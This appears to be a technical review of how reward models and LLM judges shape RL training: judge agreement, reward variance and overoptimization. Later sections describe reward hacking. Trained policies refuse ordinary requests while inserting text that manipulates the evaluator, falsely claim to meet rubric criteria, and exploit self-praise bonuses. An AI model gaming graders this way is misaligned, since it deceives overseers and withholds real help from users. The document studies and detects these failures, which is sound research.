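Uncertainty routing can't correct errors the predictor is confident about. In Xu and colleagues' test on RM-Bench, accuracy was 6.2 points lower when only the most uncertain 44 per cent of pairs went to the judge than when all of them did. The gap was larger on the hard subset, where style favours the worse response. The predictor alone scored 44.9 per cent on that subset, which is worse than guessing. Routing raised the score to 65.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent when the judge evaluated every pair.

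Moya and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose the verifier gives the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients then follow the same distribution in both cases, so no program that monitors only this record can determine which case holds. Routing by uncertainty relies on the extra assumption that the predictor errs mostly on unfamiliar input. Random checks can test that assumption because they also cover confident predictions.

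A developer can combine the two rules by giving each response its own probability q of being checked. Routing is the extreme case, with q = 1 above the threshold and q = 0 below it. The correction stays unbiased as long as q is above zero for every response, even if it is small for confident predictions. For a fixed number of checks, the variance is smallest when q is proportional to the expected size of the error. Suppose 90 responses have errors of about 0.1, ten have errors of about 0.8, and the developer can make ten checks. Checking the first group with a probability of 6 per cent and the second group with a probability of 47 per cent cuts the variance by two thirds compared with checking every response with a probability of 10 per cent.

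In GRPO, the damage a wrong reward does depends on the other rewards in the group. A hack that is the only pass in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +0.58 if it is one of 12 passes. Checking the lone pass therefore corrects a much larger advantage, so Li and colleagues start with the groups that have the fewest passes. When they also changed the group correction to check such groups more often, its accuracy rose by 6.8 points in one run and came within 1.2 points of their own method. They had chosen the checking probabilities using 5,250 strong-check labels from outside the run, more than three times the 1,498 used in training.

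Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, also choose labels by their effect on the advantages. Where they have no label, they score responses by majority vote, which treats the policy's most common answer to a problem as correct. Suppose six of eight responses answer 12 and two answer 15. If 15 is right, the correct label reverses the sign of every advantage, and the distance between the old and new lists of advantages is 5.66. If neither answer is right, all the advantages become zero and the distance is 2.83. The label is more useful in the first case, even though the majority is the same size in both.

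Computing this distance requires the label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it from the policy's activations, the lengths of its responses and how far its answers agree. The method uses the majority votes that look reliable, obtains labels for the doubtful prompts where they should help most, and drops the remaining prompts. With labels for 20 per cent of prompts, it consistently beat training on majority votes alone and came much closer to the results of training with every label. But its classifiers can also be wrong with high confidence, and the method doesn't randomly check the votes it accepts.

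## Whether a more accurate predictor trains a better model

Routing, random checks and corrections all cost money and are meant to bring the rewards closer to the expensive evaluator's scores. The money is well spent only if closer agreement trains a better policy. In principle it should, because training makes the policy produce responses that get high rewards. If those rewards agree with the evaluator more often, the evaluator should score the responses more highly.

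Developers usually measure agreement on stored responses, so this argument assumes that the agreement carries over to the responses the policy writes later. It also assumes that the measure of agreement reflects what the update uses, and that the policy learns faster from a more accurate reward.

### Five ways to score four responses

Suppose four responses to one prompt have true scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

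| Scorer | Scores | Mean error | Pairs in the right order | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 6 of 6 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Adds 0.3 to each | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.3 | 6 of 6 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 of 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Swaps the middle two | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 of 6 | −1.34, +0.45, −0.45, +1.34 |
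| Shrinks every gap a hundredfold | 0.497, 0.499, 0.501, 0.503 | 0.2 | 6 of 6 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

The scorer that adds 0.3 has the largest mean error, yet it trains the policy exactly as the correct scores would. The scorer that always gives 0.5 has a smaller mean error but provides no training signal. Counting the correctly ordered pairs distinguishes these two scorers, but the shrunken scores also order every pair correctly. GRPO gets the right advantages from the shrunken scores only because it divides by the standard deviation. RLOO doesn't, so its advantages would be no larger than 0.004 and the policy would hardly change.

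### Twelve judges and the policies they trained

Plesner and colleagues used more than 11,000 H100 hours to test the link between agreement and training results. They first screened 52 off-the-shelf models as rubric judges on HealthBench answers, using Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts as the reference. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 95.5 per cent, excluding one model that answered only a single criterion. Opus itself had the highest accuracy, grading three criteria per call with brief reasoning.

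They selected 12 of these judges and used their verdicts to train policies with GRPO. On HealthBench, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On PRBench, a collection of finance and legal tasks with expert-written rubrics, they trained only the 8-billion-parameter model. Some runs never finished, so not every judge trained every policy. Three reference evaluators (Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then measured the judges' agreement and the quality of the trained policies. The table shows averages over the three evaluators for nine of the judges, on a mixture of hard and ordinary HealthBench tasks.

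| Training judge | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 flash preview | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
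| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

On the mixed tasks, GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference evaluators more closely than Grok 4.20 did (F1 of 0.81 against 0.71), but the 8B policy trained with GPT oss 20B scored lower (0.37 against 0.46). The same was true on the hard tasks, where GPT oss 20B had a higher F1 (0.78 against 0.71) but its policy had a lower score (0.28 against 0.32). Grok's agreement figures are identical for the mixed and hard tasks, so one measurement may have been used for both.

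Very weak judges could make a policy much worse. LFM2 24B was right about half the time, no better than chance. The 8B policy trained with it avoided a large drop, but the 4B and 1.7B policies ended far below their untrained scores. The 1.7B policy's average response shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. This policy was also hard to improve with better judges. Only three of 11 raised its score on the mixed tasks, although nine did so on the hard ones. The untrained scores may be noisy, since the 4B model starts above the 8B model on the mixed tasks.

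The failure of the Qwen3 8B judge is more worrying, because it couldn't have been predicted from the judge's agreement. On hard tasks Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B, which trained some of the best policies. Yet all three policies trained on Qwen3 8B's verdicts finished below their untrained scores. The 8B policy started from the same model as the judge, but the other two policies collapsed as well, so self-judging can't be the whole explanation. In the screening, Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8 per cent of criteria, while nearly all the other selected judges always returned one. Plesner and colleagues leave the cause open.

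### What a cheap judge gives up

Plesner and colleagues also asked how much quality a developer loses by choosing a judge mainly on price. They compared two cheap choices with the best judge in each of 18 cases, one for each combination of three datasets, two difficulty levels and three reference evaluators. They included only judges with a finished run and a cost estimate.

| Choice of judge | Grading cost saved | Average gap from the best policy | Share of the available gain |
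|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 0.010 | 95% |
| Cheapest with accuracy of at least 80% | 99.7% | 0.027 | 82% |

The cheaper choice lost much more on the mixed HealthBench tasks than it did on average, capturing only 46 per cent of the available gain. Plesner and colleagues also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing which policies scored well, so a developer starting on a new task couldn't count on picking as good a model.

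Their results offer some support for choosing by agreement. Gemma 4 31B had the highest average F1 in all six combinations of dataset and difficulty. Always using it would have left a gap of 0.013 and captured 91 per cent of the gain. However, always using the second-cheapest judge, without measuring agreement, would have captured 85 per cent.

The better judges have little room to improve their agreement with the reference evaluators, who agreed with each other on 84 to 91 per cent of criteria. Gemma 4 31B agreed with them on 86 per cent on average. On the finance tasks, six of eight judges trained policies that scored 0.45 or 0.46, although the judges' F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. The policies' scores may be close partly because of the token limit. By the end of training, PRBench policies averaged about 4,900 tokens per response under a limit of 5,000, which cut off between 35 and 96 per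 cent of responses.

In a regression analysis, the usefulness of agreement depended on whether the collapsed runs were included. Without the Qwen3 8B judge, judge identity explained an extra 25.5 per cent of the variation in policy scores, and accuracy alone explained 16.5 per cent. For the 8B policy alone, with that judge included, judge identity explained 43.4 per cent, but no single summary of a judge's verdicts explained more than 4.3 per cent.

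Two judges with the same F1 can make different kinds of errors. In an earlier experiment by Plesner and two coauthors, random errors in up to 20 per cent of unit-test results lowered the policy's reward by only about one point. A judge that consistently misgrades one kind of answer could do more harm than one with the same F1 whose errors are random.

No policy in the main study learned from a reference evaluator's verdicts, so the 0.010 gap is measured from the best judge tested, and a policy trained on Opus's verdicts might have scored higher. Plesner and colleagues also ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between judges may be chance. The judges were all off-the-shelf models, whereas a trained predictor may learn shortcuts from its training data, such as recognising who wrote an answer. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about amortisation.

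### Agreement on responses the policy actually writes

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses it scores. They treated the scores from one reward model, ArmoRM, as the true scores, and trained five others on pairs labelled with them. Some pairs came from Pythia-2.8B, the policy to be trained, and the rest were other models' responses from UltraFeedback.

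| Share of training prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A developer who tested these models on UltraFeedback would choose the last one, which is the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models were poor at training policies when their accuracy was high on stored responses but low on the policy's own. The table describes the policy before training, so even a test on the policy's own responses covers only the start of a run.

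In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked a predictor's accuracy throughout training. The predictor, built by their employer FuturixAI, has about 26 billion parameters and outputs the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled responses from other models, then kept the predictor fixed while using it to reward Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. A program checked the 25,600 rollouts against the answer key, but its results did not affect the rewards.

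The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers among responses with similar predictions. It was 0.074 for the predictor and 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model, which read the probability from its next-token prediction. Training a policy on the predictor's rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH500 test from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, almost matching the 76.9 per cent of a policy trained on the answer key. Plesner and colleagues' experiment lacks this comparison. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points.

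The predictor was less reliable on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the predictor's average prediction was 0.28, while 17 per cent of the responses were correct. The resulting policy scored 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for the policy trained with the answer key. That difference is not statistically significant, and testing a single checkpoint twice gave scores of 74.85 and 73.90 per cent.

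Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful reward, because a predictor can be perfectly calibrated using only the difficulty of each problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor's predictor captured more than difficulty, because at every level of difficulty it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than the other judge did. They had predicted that it would also train a better policy than the other judge, but they count the hypothesis containing that prediction as only partly supported.

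### Finer scores from a less accurate judge

Accuracy on single criteria also may not reflect how well a judge separates complete responses. If a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, yes-or-no verdicts allow only four different total scores, so a group of eight responses must contain ties. Whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion allow 31.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They counted how often two responses in a group tied, and how often every response in the group received the same score. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings and uniform groups in seven. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models.

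| Judge | Effect of ratings on the judge's accuracy | Test scores on which the rating-trained policy did better |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in three of four settings | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in all four settings | 7 of 8 |

Accuracy and policy quality moved in opposite directions for both judges. With GPT-OSS-20B, the finer scale seems to have helped the policy more than the lost accuracy hurt it. But many of the differences between policies are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the policies, is from the same family as one of the judges.

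Higher accuracy did go with better training results in another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Asking the judge for its verdict before its written critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. This order didn't consistently reduce ties, so the more accurate verdicts themselves may have helped training.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward can teach slowly

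Razin and colleagues provide a theory of how the spacing between scores affects the speed of learning. They define the reward variance for a prompt x as

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the current policy. It is high when the reward separates the responses that this policy tends to write. For the four correct scores in the first table, taken as equally likely, the reward variance is 0.05. Shrinking the gaps a hundredfold reduces it to 0.000005 without changing the ranking.

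If all likely responses have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that it also can't grow quickly during training, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount therefore grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

For the shrunken scores, this minimum time is about 22 times as long as for the correct ones.

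A developer could compensate for a uniform shrinkage in rewards by raising the learning rate. Correcting a reward is harder when most of its range covers responses the policy never writes. Suppose a reward model gives nonsense 0 and every competent answer between 0.90 and 0.91. Training on it can stop a weak policy from writing nonsense, but it barely distinguishes between a strong policy's answers. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, even when the policies start with the same average true reward.

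They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. This can happen when the inaccurate reward scores a single excellent response far above all the others. With 1,000 possible responses, it might correctly rank only the 999 pairs that contain the excellent response, or 0.2 per cent of all pairs. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every response, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in language models.

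Their experiments with Pythia-2.8B suggest that this can happen in practice. One reward model was made by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it 100 per cent accuracy but a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the unmodified scores. It raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate models in the earlier table. In the first couple of epochs, some of the learned reward models also raised the true reward faster than unmodified ArmoRM did. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising earlier with the learned models than with ArmoRM and could fall, for reasons explained in the next section.

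After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward, accuracy on the policy's own pairs at −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These figures come from about half a dozen reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. In tests with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own reward most for every policy, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate.

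### When GRPO rescales the rewards

Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation corrects for low variance if the scores are free of noise. But if each shrunken score also contains a random error with standard deviation 0.005, the variance of the errors is 0.000025, five times that of the real differences. About five sixths of the variation in the advantages is then noise after the division. The same errors would hardly matter next to the original gaps of 0.2.

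*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for agents trained with GRPO, the minimum noise in the update for a prompt grows in inverse proportion to the prompt's reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), training with a Bradley–Terry reward model produced better and more varied responses without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

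There is also evidence for the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that, on mathematics problems, the division helped most in the middle of training, when reward variance was moderate, and that noisy gradients could reduce the benefit early on. A developer with a learned predictor therefore needs to know whether the spread within a group reflects real differences in quality.

Xie and colleagues found that their 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on stored answers but trained the worst policy. They conclude that developers should choose a judge by the quality of the policy it trains.

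### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by what they do to training. Their analysis treats training as a competition for probability. In the simplest case, where changing one response's probability has no direct effect on similar responses, each response is pulled upwards or downwards at a rate of

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

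A common response with a moderately good reward can therefore pull much harder than a rare one with an excellent reward.

| Error in the reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy learns to write the bad response |
| A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |
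| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the response is one of the best |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless |
| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Helpful, because the policy no longer gets stuck on it |

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, and 69 bad responses each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1 per cent. The average reward is −0.44. The pull on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains so much probability that the best one becomes rarer at first, even though every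 score is correct.

If the predictor wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98, the best response's pull rises to 0.020, and the mediocre one's becomes slightly negative, leaving the best response as the only one with a positive pull. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The result can change when responses resemble each other. If learning the mediocre response also makes the best one more likely, the correct reward need not slow the policy down.

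The claim that errors on rare responses are harmless is also limited, because the proof covers a fixed length of training. The initial probability of those responses must shrink exponentially as that length grows, so the proof gives little reassurance for a long run.

Shang and colleagues tested the effect of mediocre responses with Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, it could learn only that one with half points, but it learned both with the stricter reward. When the constraints were about equally easy initially, both rewards tended to work well. In other cases, the model learned both constraints with half points but failed to with the stricter reward, which is likely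 when it almost never meets both by chance.

Rubrics give partial credit in the same way, so a predictor that reproduces a rubric's scores perfectly can still train the policy to satisfy only the easy criteria. This would be a fault in the rubric, so closer agreement with the evaluator being predicted wouldn't fix it.

### Predicting which reward model will train best

The classification suggests a better way to measure accuracy. Ordinary ranking accuracy penalises a reward model whenever it scores a worse response above a better one. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy ignores the mistake if all the worse responses score below the policy's average score. For example, if the policy averages 0.5, a reward model that gives the better response 0.3 and the worse one 0.4 isn't penalised, because training would discourage both.

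Four language models were each trained with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the source of true scores. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the predictions. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made them markedly worse.

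Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but consider it too expensive for routine use. They built a benchmark that measures 12 properties of a reward model across 12 domains, and checked which properties best matched people's preferences between policies trained with those reward models.

A developer with only a few candidate predictors could instead train the policy briefly with each and have the expensive evaluator grade the results. This tests each predictor on the policy and prompts it will be used with, and would probably expose a failure like that of the Qwen3 8B judge. But a short trial favours rewards that improve the policy quickly. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it would have ranked some of the learned reward models above the true reward.

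## How training exploits a predictor's errors

When a predictor is tested before the policy is trained, each of its errors counts in proportion to how often the untrained policy writes the responses it affects. Training then makes the overrated responses more common, so an error that has little effect on the test result can end up determining most of the rewards.

### A rare error that takes over

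Many training methods subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from where it started. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones. It is zero if they are the same. The objective is

average predicted score − (1/β) · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where β is the optimisation pressure. A higher β weakens the penalty. (This β is the inverse of the one in the DPO loss.) If π is the starting policy and r̂ the predicted score, the policy that maximises the objective is

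π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(β · r̂(x, y))

To get the new probabilities, multiply each response's old probability by exp(βr̂) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's outputs is bad. Its true score is −1, but the predictor gives it 1. Every other output is good and has a true and predicted score of 0. The predictor's mean squared error is 0.001 × 2², or 0.004, which would look excellent in a test. At β = 10, the bad outputs have a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰, or 22.0, and the good ones have a weight of 0.999, so about 96 per cent of the trained policy's outputs are bad.

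| β | Share of bad outputs | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.96 | −0.96 |

The predictor's mean squared error on the policy's outputs has risen from 0.004 to 3.8, although the predictor hasn't changed. A larger test before training might not have helped much, because 1,000 random responses have a 37 per cent chance of containing no bad output.

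The formula describes where training would end up, and a real run may stop well before that. But training would soon sample an error this common, because one of Plesner and colleagues' training steps, with 960 rollouts, would contain about one bad output. As the only high scorer in its group of eight, that output would get an advantage of +2.65. An output with a probability of one in a billion poses much less risk, because training would probably never sample it, and β would have to exceed 20 before such outputs made up half of the total.

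The KL penalty doesn't depend on whether the predictor's score is correct. A rare output wrongly scored 1 spreads in exactly the same way as a rare excellent response that deserves the score, so lowering β prevents the policy from learning either.

### Scores that rise together and then part

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. This reference model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. When a policy then trained on a proxy's scores, those scores kept rising, while the reference model's scores rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

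reference score = d(a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, it peaks at d = 10.3 and is back at its starting level by d = 28. Reducing b to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 20.1, so a modest improvement in the proxy can allow much more training.

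Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the reference score.

In their experiment, the reference model is correct by definition. In practice, the expensive evaluator makes mistakes too. If h is the score a response deserves, r the expensive evaluator's score and r̂ the predictor's, the total error is

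r̂ − h = (r − h) + (r̂ − r)

The predictor's total error is the evaluator's error, r − h, plus the error in predicting the evaluator's score, r̂ − r. If a response deserves 2 out of 9, the evaluator gives it 8 and the predictor gives it 9, then the first error is 6 and the second is 1. Using the evaluator to grade the response would remove only the second error.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

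Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the compute-intensive evaluator. It labelled the judges' training data and later graded the trained policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. Some judges, built from Qwen3 models, learned to output the evaluator's scores directly. Others also learned from its written reasoning, then went through a round of GRPO that rewarded scores close to the evaluator's.

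The table shows how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on stored responses (0 is chance, 100 is perfect agreement) and how gpt-oss-120b's scores changed for the policies trained using those judges.

| Judge | Agreement | Evaluator's score for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the evaluator | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
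| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the evaluator | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the evaluator | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but policies trained with it earned far better scores from the evaluator than those trained with the 14B judge. Nearly all the policies reached almost the maximum score from their own judge, so the difference didn't show in the training reward. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the 14B judge, and it didn't prevent the decline either.

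The policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Liu and colleagues found that one of the strongest, a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B judge, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led the evaluator to judge the refusals correct. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The evaluator's instructions already included a warning against outputs written to manipulate the score, and several attempts to prevent this with a stronger warning failed.

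The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares responses with those of a baseline model in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative writing part, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4, but only 39.1 per cent on the hard prompts. A Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts, also by manipulating the evaluator. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the study doesn't show whether newer models are as easy to manipulate.

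The judges without reasoning added their own errors, which the evaluator could detect. With the reasoning judges, the policy found an error that the evaluator shared, so the evaluator's score rose while the responses became useless. The judges plausibly acquired this weakness when they learned from the evaluator's reasoning. An untuned Qwen3-4B judge also gave its policies rapidly rising rewards, but the evaluator's scores for them improved only a little, which suggests that learning from the evaluator affected what the policies learned to exploit.

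### Credit for claiming to meet the rubric

A policy can exploit a judge's errors even when a rubric gives the judge specific criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy could earn credit by stating that its answer was complete and correct. In one example, the judge gave full marks to a response that claimed to include a derivation but didn't.

The policy was first trained to imitate a larger model's answers and then trained with GRPO on science questions, with Qwen3-32B grading its responses against rubrics. After 600 steps, a search for phrases about correctness or the rubric flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. Qwen3-32B graded these again, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote evidence for each criterion about content.

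| Stage of scoring | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| Regrading of flagged responses | 0.422 |
| Removal of credit with missing or empty evidence | 0.404 |

The flagged responses lost an average of 0.54 points in the regrading. The final check could only remove credit, so the last figure may be slightly too low. For 41.2 per cent of prompts, all eight responses had originally received full marks, so GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from on those prompts.

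The imitation stage is one likely cause. The larger model had seen the rubric and was told to maximise its score, so the policy may have copied such claims from its answers. However, removing that instruction led to a different shortcut, in which the policy wrote directions for producing an answer instead of the answer itself. Regrading reduced that policy's score from 0.677 to 0.362.

In the method that Wang and colleagues propose, the policy instead begins by writing its own responses, and a larger model that can see the rubric supplies probabilities for each next token. After GRPO, the phrase search flagged only 1.7 per cent of this policy's responses, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. Responses that the search missed kept their original scores, so this comparison could miss less obvious shortcuts. When GPT-4o mini applied similarly strict rules to every held-out answer,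 the proposed method still scored higher than imitation followed by GRPO, but the margins were small, at 0.735 to 0.682 for the 3B policy and 0.829 to 0.815 for the 7B policy.

### Which shortcuts a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time to an otherwise ordinary judge:

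training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. They tested four features on instruction following and on medical questions, using Qwen3-4B as the policy. In six of the eight settings, the policy exploited the bonus while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell.

The odds ratio in the next table compares how common the feature was among good and poor responses in the first 60 steps. If 20 per cent of good responses and 30 per cent of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and their ratio is 0.58.

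| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

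On both tasks, the policy found a shortcut sooner when the feature was more common in good responses, probably because ordinary learning made such features more frequent before the bonus had much effect. The starting steps depend on the chosen thresholds, and six runs are too few to establish a general rule. But a developer who stopped monitoring at step 400 would have missed self-praise on both tasks, which suggests that a policy that shows no shortcuts early in training may still find one later.

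The damage also varied. On an instruction-following test, the starting model scored 31.7 per cent, the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language model agent could find the starting step from the training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and combined rewards, but not the separate bonus. Its best version compared responses from different stages of training and came within 20 steps of the starting step on average. Simpler monitors that checked each step on its own missed three of the six cases.

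### Removing criteria at random

A policy can learn a shortcut because the same criterion rewards that shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. It scores all responses in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Randomly removing criteria doesn't change the relative size of the advantages on average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but it adds noise, mostly to responses that depend on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose response A leads its group on a single criterion worth 4 points, and response B leads on four criteria worth 1 point each. With a 50 per cent chance of removing each criterion, both responses lead by 2 points on average. A's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while B's has a standard deviation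 of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, graded the policies' answers to separate test prompts. Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72 per cent. The table gives the average score from Claude between steps 400 and 600.

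| Policy | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are too small to trust, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run that used 50 per cent dropout, the score was 23.1 instead of 26.2. That is almost the same as the score without dropout. The 8B science gains of 6 to 7 points are more convincing.

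Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. By step 600, the 8B science policy had fallen from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8 per cent, so a developer who can get occasional grades from a stronger judge would gain more by keeping the best checkpoint than by using dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

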